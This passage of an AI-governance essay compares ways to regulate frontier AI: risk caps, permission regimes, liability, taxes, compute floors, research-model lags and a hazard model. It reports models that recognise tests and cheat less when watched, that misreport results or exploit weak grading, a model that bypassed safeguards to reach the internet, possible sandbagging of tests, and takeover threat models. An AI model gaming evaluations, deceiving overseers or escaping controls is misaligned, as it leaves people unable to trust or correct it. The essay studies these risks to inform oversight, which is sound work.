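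A check before release comes too late to prevent those dangers, but it is well timed to prevent misuse by outsiders. A would-be terrorist gets little help from a model that only vetted employees can use, and the danger grows a great deal once anyone can open an account.

### Safety cases and a cap on risk

At each stage somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough. A safety case sets out the argument that it is, with the evidence behind each step, so that other people can check for mistakes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which covers one system, from a company's safety framework, which is a policy for the whole organisation. A developer could also use a safety case to show how it had followed the vaguer parts of its framework.

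Suppose a company wants to use a new model as a coding agent on its own servers for a month. It estimates a 5% chance that the model seriously attempts sabotage, a 10% chance that its monitors miss the attempt, and a 20% chance that a missed attempt causes irreversible harm. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% risk of irreversible harm for the month.

An assessor can now question each number. The 10%, for instance, may come from tests on models that weren't trying to hide anything. A model that attempts sabotage is probably better than average at avoiding monitors. If the monitors miss half of its attempts, the risk rises to 0.5%, five times the original estimate. Neither figure is very reliable, but the company and the assessor know what they disagree about and which experiment might settle it.

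The AI Futures Project favours a risk cap, which would turn such judgements into a legal limit. The government would require several outside assessors, each with roughly an employee's access, to estimate the risk that each company's operations would create over a coming period. It would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and could require each company to stay below, for example, a 1% existential risk per month.

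The 1% comes from openly speculative numbers. The AI Futures Project imagines that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at nearly all mental work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%, and guesses that regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, this comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

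The proposed cap would permit up to a 40% chance of losing control of the world, which is extraordinarily high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as the AI Futures Project points out, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per hour of flight. The cap's designers based it on what they think one country could achieve while others keep developing AI, and they would tighten it if China adopted similar rules. They also think that even 1% might be extremely hard to reach.

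Unlike a rule that only limits compute, a cap on estimated risk rewards anything that makes a company safer. A company could switch to a less efficient but safer type of model, pay for heavy monitoring, or give a named person the authority to shut down a misbehaving model. Each of these would lower its estimated risk and could allow it to keep developing.

The main difficulty is that nobody could check the estimates against experience. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of takeover every month, there would still be about a 70% chance of no takeover in the first year. If the risk were a tenth of that, the chance would be about 96%, so a year without a takeover would be little help in judging which assessors were right. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. One possible threshold is "The CEO can no longer turn off their own datacenter". A billion deaths would be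 a much clearer threshold, but far too late to be useful. The AI Futures Project adds that METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimates of risk, so even experienced evaluators would have to do something new.

A regime that depends on judgement is also easier to abuse. A government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. The cap covers near-term risk, so a company might neglect research whose benefits would come only years later. For these reasons the AI Futures Project would start with simpler rules and move to a cap once the government is ready to run it well.

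### How long permission delays a model

Under a permission rule, a company with good evidence that its model is safe loses only the time officials need to review it. Delays would be longest when nobody knew how to produce that evidence, perhaps because no test could distinguish a well-behaved model from one that was pretending. The rule would then act as a pause until the science improved.

Anthropic's current training delay is a voluntary version of this, meant to give the company time to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights. Stanton reports that, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic set the date and will decide for itself whether the improvements are good enough. Under Amodei's proposed law, officials who disagreed could extend the delay.

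Two laws that require the same tests could slow AI development by very different amounts, depending on whether a company can release an AI system when the results are unclear. Amodei, whose model for regulation is the FAA, argued in a June essay that the government should block or reverse releases that fall short of high safety standards. Aircraft makers have to show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers, so a design with unclear results stays grounded. Under Anthropic's own framework, a company could generally go ahead with a release after unclear results, unless the evaluator had lacked time or access.

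Under a proposed federal framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it couldn't block one. If it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. But if developers had to wait for an answer however long it took, an understaffed agency would cause an unintended pause that has little to do with risk.

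### Whether the tests are reliable

A permission regime assumes that a model behaves in real use roughly as it did in the tests. This assumption became harder to believe in 2026, because the newest models often detect that they are being tested.

In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic measured how far the model treated each situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a second AI model then scored it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour,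 so readers can't tell whether the audit made Mythos look better than it is.

A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A regulator who saw only the runs labelled as a benchmark would think that Fable 5.2 cheated about an eighth as often as Fable 5.1, when it cheated more than half as often in the unlabelled runs.

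Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on average across a wider set of these traps, against roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and in some of the traps it misreported which numbers its own code used. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is mainly better at avoiding recognisable traps. peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and later dropped a title that described the model as paranoid. The drop from 34% to 7% comes from a single artificial task, so it isn't a general measure of how far tests understate bad behaviour.

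Tests can miss abilities as well as intentions. Testing one agent at a time reveals little about what 1,200 agents can do once they find a way to communicate, as OpenAI discovered in July. A company might also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it.

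Outside evaluators often have too little access to notice such problems. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release through an API, with some information from Anthropic. In September it concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. For a broader view, METR refers readers to its later 11-week investigation, which used much more internal information. METR did the earlier work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. A licensed tester would need better access, and the company being tested shouldn't be able to edit the tester's findings.

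These problems weaken some safety cases more than others. The safest argument is that a model isn't capable of something dangerous. In September, Anthropic could still argue this about novel chemical and biological weapons, though with "some uncertainty". It could no longer do so for known weapons, because it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training produce them. The case for releasing the public version therefore relied on safeguards. As models improve, more safety cases will have to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and a model that recognises tests can fake good behaviour more easily than it can fake the other grounds for a safety case.

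Testing is still worthwhile because dangerous behavior in a test reveals a real problem, whether or not the model noticed it was being tested. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A permission regime can therefore catch some dangerous models but can't certify that the rest are safe, so officials would need to keep monitoring approved models and be able to withdraw them quickly.

### Making companies pay for harm

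Liability avoids part of this problem because a court can wait to see what happens. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Under a duty of care, it pays only if the victim shows that it fell short of a reasonable standard. Strict liability is attractive for frontier AI because nobody is sure what reasonable care would be, and a company that has to pay for any harm has a reason to find out.

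The legal economist Steven Shavell set out the classic comparison between liability and safety regulation. In Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the choice depends on four conditions:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risks better than officials do, liability has an advantage, because it lets companies act on what they know.
- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed a company's assets, liability deters too little.
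- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If victims may never sue, for example because they can't trace the harm to its source, liability also deters too little.
- **Administrative cost.** Regulation costs money even when nothing goes wrong, while the costs of liability arise mostly after harm.

Frontier companies know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. For catastrophic risk, the other conditions mostly favour regulation. A large disaster could bankrupt any company, and it may be hard to prove which model helped an attacker. In the worst cases, there would be no courts left to hear the claim. Supervising about five companies is also cheap compared with the damage at stake. For smaller harms, such as faulty code or bad financial advice, liability could easily be the better choice.

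Liability is a weaker incentive for a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) modelled this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. For example, an AI company might have assets of $50 billion and a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that cut the chance to 0.2% would cost $2 billion and prevent $8 billion of expected damage, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $400 million, and it would save money by going without.

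Raising the damages that a court can award wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay them. Compulsory insurance might help. If the company had to insure the full $1 trillion, the fair premium would be $10 billion without the safeguard and $2 billion with it, so spending $2 billion on the safeguard would save the company $8 billion in premiums. With partial cover, the safeguard in this example would pay for itself only if the company and its insurer together stood to lose at least $250 billion.

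This solution needs an insurer that can pay such sums and check whether the safeguard is working. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have recently been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. If a few insurers offered it, they would decide which models companies could build, and would need the same uncertain tests as a government.

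Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argued that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability falls short because companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Consistent with this, under Anthropic's framework compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give a company immunity under state law. Without such a clause, a company could use its permit as a defence in court, which would weaken its incentive to look for dangers that the official tests had missed.

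### Taxing the risk

A government could also charge companies in advance, through taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys possible taxes on company profits, AI services and particular AI activities. A tax could discourage harm and also raise money to compensate people who bear the costs of AI or to fund regulators. The paper also discusses measurement problems, activity moving elsewhere to avoid the tax, and harm to innovation.

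These problems are serious when a tax is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Training compute would be fairly easy to measure, but a tax on it would charge a careful company as much as a reckless one that used the same amount. A tax on AI services would miss companies' internal use of AI, where some of the worst dangers arise. A tax on the risk itself would have the right target, but someone would have to estimate the risk, which raises the same difficulties as the AI Futures Project's cap.

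Guerreiro and colleagues identify a further problem, which arises when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. In their model, a developer decides how many people may use a new AI system. Users benefit, but the system may also harm everyone else, and the harm grows with the number of users. In simplified form, society should want the system released only if

*b* ≥ (*N* + *χ*) × *h*

where *b* is the net benefit per user, *N* is the size of the population, *χ* is the developer's own exposure to the harm and *h* is the expected harm. Without regulation the developer counts only its own exposure, so it releases the system whenever *b* ≥ *χ* × *h*. This is a much weaker test.

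If everyone agreed about *h*, a tax equal to the damage that the system actually does to the public would fix this, because the developer would face the full cost of its decision. But a developer who believes that *h* is a tenth of what the regulator thinks expects a tax bill a tenth as large, and releases systems that the regulator would hold back. A developer who is sure that the harm will be zero ignores the tax, however high the rate. In this model, making a company pay afterwards does little to restrain overconfident developers, who are probably the ones a regulator should worry about most.

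Taxing the expected harm in advance works better, because the regulator's estimate determines the amount owed. In the model, such a tax can lead the developer to the right final decision on release by taking all the revenue from a system that would do more harm than good. It goes wrong earlier, when the developer chooses how many people should try the system first, because the regulator has to know what the developer believes to set the right rate. More optimistic developers should pay more, so every developer has a reason to pretend to be worried. The regulator therefore sets one rate for everyone, which is too low for some and too high for others.

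The model's solution is a two-stage permission regime. If uncertainty is high, the regulator limits the number of people who may use the system in a trial. It then approves a full release or orders a withdrawal, depending on the results. Developers in the model are never more worried than the regulator, so they all use their full allowance, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. The method also works if companies can't pay for all the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real trial of this kind.

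An earlier version of the research, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found instead that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the ideal. This change is a reason not to rely too heavily on either result. The 2026 version also measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so it can't show that permission works well when those beliefs are wrong. It recommends liability and similar charges where developers know much more than officials, the two sides broadly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment.

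The model also fits some dangers better than others. In the model, a small trial is safe because the harm depends on the number of users and the regulator can still withdraw the system afterwards. That is a reasonable description of fraud or disinformation, but not of an AI system that could copy itself out of its developer's servers, where one user, or none, might be enough to cause the disaster. If a release can't be reversed, the model reduces to a much simpler rule, which is to allow the system only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. For loss of control, the regulator might have to make that choice before the trial begins.

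## Rules that limit the speed of development

Speed rules restrict something that goes into making a model, such as compute or the AI tools that researchers use. Regulators can enforce them by counting chips and checking dates, even if they can't tell whether a new model is safe or predict how it will behave. But a simple speed rule slows careful and careless companies alike. Choosing a rule is also harder than calling for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and expected policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless somebody worked out a better one first.

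### A pause with all compute serving customers

The bluntest rule would require frontier companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could keep selling their existing models, but they couldn't train new ones, run experiments or use their own models to write research code. The AI Futures Project puts this rule first among its four options because it is the easiest to set up. If catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away, the group might skip this pause on development and start with a milder rule.

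*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pacing, sets out what a regulator would have to observe under each of six rules. For this pause, an inspector must confirm that nobody is using compute to train or improve models. This is simpler than most inspections because any experiment breaks the rule, so the inspector doesn't have to ask what an experiment is for.

A loose definition of "customer" would let companies evade the rule. Two companies could each sell the other's researchers access to its best model. A company could also run experiments on chips rented through another firm. The rule would have to define an outside customer narrowly and cover rented compute.

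The strict version of the pause has a major drawback for safety, because it also stops safety research, which needs compute too. Gan also considers a pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. That makes better use of the time, but the inspector then has to check that this compute is really used for safety research.

Companies also keep getting more chips during a pause. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company that stopped for a year would have four times as much when it started again. It could then follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it went back to using half, it would do research faster than before the pause. This extra compute is called an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly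 lifts or evades the limit and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been without it. A government could therefore make a sudden jump in progress less likely by ending a pause in stages.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

One way to limit the speed of AI development is to allow only a little capability research. Under the AI Futures Project's second option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. These minimum shares are called compute floors. They would leave at most 5% for training, experiments and AI agents working on new capabilities.

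Gan assumes that an unregulated company with 100 units of compute would use 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers.

| Use of compute | Before the floors | After the floors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 45 | 70 |
| Safety research | 5 | 25 |
| Capability research | 50 | 5 |

Customers get over 50% more compute, safety research gets five times as much as before, and capability research gets a tenth as much. Capability research would still run at more than a tenth of its former speed, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. If quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, as in one of Gan's illustrations, then cutting it to a tenth reduces the speed to 1/√10 of what it was, or about 32%.

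The limit then loosens as the company buys more chips. If compute doubles every six months, 5% of it will equal the original 50 units after about 20 months. Some safety research also improves capabilities, which the AI Futures Project assumes would be equivalent to another 5% of compute. In the example, this would raise the speed to about 45% and shorten the 20 months to 14. Floors that never change would therefore slow progress only temporarily.

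Real companies may start from a different split of compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a later proposal from the same group, Larsen and Dean (2026) use an example in which capability research takes 64% of compute and customers get only 19%. They would cap the share for capability research directly, which leaves the company more choice about how to use the rest. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to prepare something more durable.

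An inspector would need to know how a company classifies its compute, and a company that wanted to go faster would try to misclassify it. For example, serving customers can help research if the company trains on the conversations. The disclosure form that Larsen and Dean propose shows the share of customer traffic used for training. Safety work is the hardest to classify because the same experiment can improve both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

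The AI Futures Project would have companies publish their safety work, to discourage them from using compute reserved for safety to do capability research. A company that did so would pay the full cost of the research and then have to share the results with every competitor. An auditor would mostly have to check that the company had published its code and results, without deciding whether each of thousands of experiments was really about safety. Outsiders could spot blatant abuse in the published work.

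A company won't want to test safety methods on its most advanced code if it has to publish that code, so researchers may study systems that differ from the ones that matter. A company that publishes capability research loses its private advantage, but the research still contributes to progress, since careless developers can read the results too. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if a company spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask an auditor to let them withhold more. If the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress, the government would raise the floor to about 25%.

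The project presents this design tentatively and considers an alternative in which auditors check that the research is about safety and estimate how much the company's own models would gain from it. This would let researchers work on the company's real systems, but auditors would have to make the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

The government would adjust the floors based on measured AI capability. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, possibly with more weight on dangerous skills such as automated AI research. The government would raise the floors if the index rose faster than it wanted, and could lower them if progress was slower than necessary. It would have to make small adjustments, because in the example above, raising the customer floor from 70% to 72% would cut capability research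 from 5 units to 3, a reduction of 40%.

Outside testers would have to measure internal models as well as public ones, and they should keep some of the questions secret so that companies can't train on them. A company that wanted lower floors would have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests. The measurements would also lag behind development, because nobody can test a model until it exists. If progress suddenly accelerated, the floors would still reflect the previous model's results.

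### A lag on the models that do research

Under the AI Futures Project's third option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. A company could still train a more capable model and sell it immediately, but that model couldn't help build its successors until the nine months had passed.

A research-model lag slows development only slightly when AI contributes little to research, and much more when AI does most of the work. Compared with compute floors, it would therefore allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. People who doubt rapid recursive self-improvement will happen might accept a lag because they would expect it to have little effect on companies. The rule would also delay the point at which a new model could sabotage research or give its successor the wrong goals. The public would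 probably get to use a model before the company's own researchers did, which would give people outside the company more time to notice its abilities.

An inspector would have to know which model each research task used and decide what counts as AI research. Fixing a bug in the training code probably counts, while fixing one in the payroll system doesn't. A company could also evade the rule by having its newest model write examples for training the next one. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be sensible, but companies could use any of them to hide capability research, and the AI Futures Project would remove the exemptions if companies abused them too easily.

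A company can also break the rule by using chips that nobody is monitoring. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could evade nearly every limit on AI research inputs this way, including rules that never mention compute. If he is right, even enforcing a lag requires someone to account for the company's chips.

The main drawback of a lag is that it makes research less productive, because staff have to work with older tools. Customers lose nothing at first, but they will wait longer for later models. A lag could also make research less safe for a while, because a company's researchers will have to keep using the previous model even if the newest one behaves better.

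Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a different version for people who want to slow self-improvement, though he doesn't want to slow it himself (Simon Willison's blog, 2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard wrote that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. This doesn't follow, because the second-placed company could use the best model to build a better one. Companies would probably overtake each other more often, but progress could continue.

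California may become the first state to test these rules. In early December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap research compute and impose a research-model lag from April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The lag would run from the date the company last changed a model's weights, so updating an old model would restart the lag. During the lag, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The AI Futures Project supports the bill and advised one of the organisations sponsoring it.

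In August the project had recommended either compute floors or a lag. By November two of its members, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), thought combining a cap with a lag would be best if politics were no obstacle (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag would have more benefit in the long run. They considered a cap alone about as good as a lag alone, or slightly better, but close enough that they would push for either one if it were much more feasible.

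### A ceiling on training compute

The laws in Europe and California already use training compute, but only to define which models they cover. A compute ceiling would forbid any training run above a set number of calculations. To enforce it, an inspector would need to know how many chips the company used, for how long, and how much of their capacity it used. That is fairly easy to find out for a run that occupies a large data centre for months.

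The rule gets weaker as algorithms improve, because a company can then build a better model with the same number of calculations. What matters for capability is roughly

effective compute = calculations × efficiency of the algorithms.

Suppose the ceiling on a training run is 10²⁷ calculations and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After three years, a run at the ceiling could achieve what would have taken 27 times as many calculations at the start. To keep the limit on effective compute constant, the government would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10²⁵. By then, many more companies could afford a forbidden training run, so inspectors would have far more places to watch. The threefold rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement causes the same problem.

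A broader ceiling might also slow improvement in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this effect using AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute for both training and experiments halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A ceiling on individual training runs would have little of this effect, because the company could still run as many small experiments as it liked.

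*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on all research compute and a progressive tax on research below the cap. A separate limit on each training run would be a backstop in case a company evaded the main cap.

The forecast assumes that there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. The main weakness of relying on compute limits is that this assumption could be wrong. If AI became good enough at finding better algorithms, a fixed amount of compute could support very rapid progress, and a compute ceiling would fail when people most wanted a speed limit. A research-model lag would slow progress more in that case because it restricts the AI that is finding the algorithms.

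Companies can also move compute out of the training run. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* examines a shift towards inference, which means running a model after its initial training. Companies can let a model work for longer on each problem, or use long inference runs inside the lab as part of a more complex training programme. A ceiling that counted only initial training would miss both. If it counted everything, the inspector would have to distinguish internal inference that improves a model from that used for ordinary office work.

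The ceiling would mainly burden companies that want to train the largest models and the customers who would have used those models. Smaller developers could carry on as before. But the ceiling would give the largest companies a stronger reason to look for more efficient algorithms, and they would still have those algorithms if the government later removed the ceiling.

### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei's fourth principle is a legal version of the research-model lag. He wants a line somewhere between mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

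He would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Each round of self-improvement would have to include the wait, so with a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most about six rounds a year, however quickly its models worked.

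The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could create a loophole. A company could make many small updates and argue that none was significant, even if together they added up to a large advance. SB 27 is stricter because it counts from the last change to a model's weights. The drawback of a very strict definition is that fixing a minor fault could restart the count.

The fifth principle applies to the whole industry's rate of advance. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety and security haven't improved to match. For example, a law might require better protection against theft before a company trains a model above some level of hacking ability. Companies that already had this protection could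 continue without delay, and the rest would have to stop until they caught up.

How much the fifth principle would slow the industry therefore depends on where officials set the thresholds and how hard the safety requirements are to meet. Applying it would require much the same evidence as a safety case and raise the same difficulties.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks those difficulties are too great at present. He criticizes a system in which auditors halt a company that can't argue convincingly that its model is safe to deploy. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors under commercial pressure might then approve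 dangerous models, and the companies would continue as before but with official approval.

Amodei's version avoids part of the first objection because it would block training as well as deployment, so officials could stop a company earlier. The second objection still applies fully, because a threshold is useful only if officials know what safety improvement should go with it, and nobody can yet say that with much confidence for loss of control.

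IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests a narrower condition that would apply to automated AI research. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers or making further automation safer. This is similar to a compute floor that takes effect only when the danger appears. It would place no burden on companies until then, but officials would have to notice the danger in time.

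### Fourteen days and nine months

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a mild version of the fourth principle. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait might get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

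Lifland has modelled the delays from both waiting periods. The table's nine-month figures are a rough extrapolation from his results for shorter waits.

| Wait | Most rounds of self-improvement a year | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 4 to 6 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
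| Nine months | Between 1 and 2 | Perhaps 6 to 9 months | Perhaps 15 to 18 months |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume the wait continues throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI takes over more and more of the research. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The extrapolation is even less certain, because a nine-month lag might change how companies do research in ways a short one wouldn't.

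If a company trains a better model every three months, a 14-day wait would still let its researchers use the newest model for about 11 of every 13 weeks. With a nine-month lag, they would always be three models behind. If progress sped up to a new model every month, that lag would put them nine models behind.

A fourteen-day delay gives a company time to run some tests that might catch an obvious fault before a new model can affect research. It also stops the model from starting work on its successor as soon as its training ends, and lets Anthropic practise following such a rule. Fourteen days is probably too short for much independent research on the model, or for the public to learn from using it. Nine months would allow both, but the lost research time would seriously handicap a company whose rivals didn't follow the same rule.

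Anthropic moved its training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Constantin, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect.

These judgements can both be right. A product that arrives six weeks late may lose customers to a rival. But Anthropic continued its research during those weeks, so the January run can use better methods than a November run could have, which may make up most of the lost time. A delay to training slows capabilities much more if the company also stops the research that would improve the next run.

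The extra time still had some value for security. The Straits Times reported that Amodei said the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

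Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, but this pause does little to slow its research. The Straits Times reports that the company has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which is more likely to slow research.

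## When extra time lowers the risk

Waiting periods, compute limits and pauses give safety researchers more time to learn how to control the next, more capable AI before it arrives. But they also keep existing AI systems in use for longer, and those may be dangerous too. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out when the benefit of waiting outweighs this added risk. The answer depends mostly on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

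### State hazard and step hazard

*State hazard* is the danger of having an AI system of a given capability in use. The system could escape human control in any month, so the danger adds up for as long as people keep using it. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose behaviour nobody knows yet. In Gan's analysis, step hazard depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes.

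The distinction between state risks and step risks seems to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the greater the chance that one hits the Earth.

Gan adds a stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger in the same proportion:

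hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*⁻ˢ

Here *h* is the state hazard per month of the current AI, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* is the number of units gained per month, and *s* is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves whenever *s* grows by about 0.69. In the basic version, knowledge never goes out of date, so what researchers learn from today's AI protects people equally well from later systems.

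Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of a catastrophe, which for Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is then

*P* = 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ

A monthly hazard of 0.01 adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

Slowing down can raise the risk if safety researchers learn too little in the extra time. Suppose developers need ten months to reach some level of capability. State hazard is 0.02 a month and the steps add 0.2 in total, so the cumulative hazard is 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe is 33%. At half the speed, they need twenty months. The steps still add 0.2, but state hazard now adds 0.4, so the chance rises to 45% if researchers learn nothing useful. If they learn enough to halve both hazards throughout, the chance falls to 26%.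 They would have to reduce the hazards by a third to keep the chance at 33%.

Gan proves a general version of this. If existing AI carries some danger and safety research produces nothing or very little, a constant limit on compute for capability research always makes catastrophe more likely than full speed does. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly worthless therefore has a reason to oppose this kind of slowdown, even if they are very worried about AI.

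For a pause, Gan has a simple test. If the company afterwards continues at its old pace, a month of waiting reduces the cumulative hazard by about

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly state hazard of the AI already in use. Early on, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current AI is fairly harmless, so waiting is cheap and the knowledge protects a lot. Later, the current AI is dangerous itself and there is less left to protect. In Gan's main scenario, where development at full speed takes 18 months, a month of waiting at the start saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard. From about month 16, waiting does more harm than good.

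### What the scenario assumes

The scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project, so Gan's results depend on that group's judgements. These inputs, which also underlie the group's proposed risk cap, are an 18-month takeoff that ends when AI beats top experts, a 75% chance of losing control at full speed, and around a 40% chance with regulation. The group also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, so Gan limits the delay in reaching any level of capability to 12 months.

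Gan had to assume that half of the danger at full speed is state hazard, and that three quarters of it falls in the last three months, when the most capable systems appear and progress is fastest. Gan also had to assume that the danger ends once AI has passed the top experts, for example because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors.

Gan also derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project, but less directly. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. A month of research, at its usual 5% of compute, must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because Gan chose the productivity that makes a year's pause helpful, the scenario can't be evidence that pausing helps. It is more useful for comparing rules, and for finding out how wrong the productivity estimate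 can be before a rule fails.

### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline

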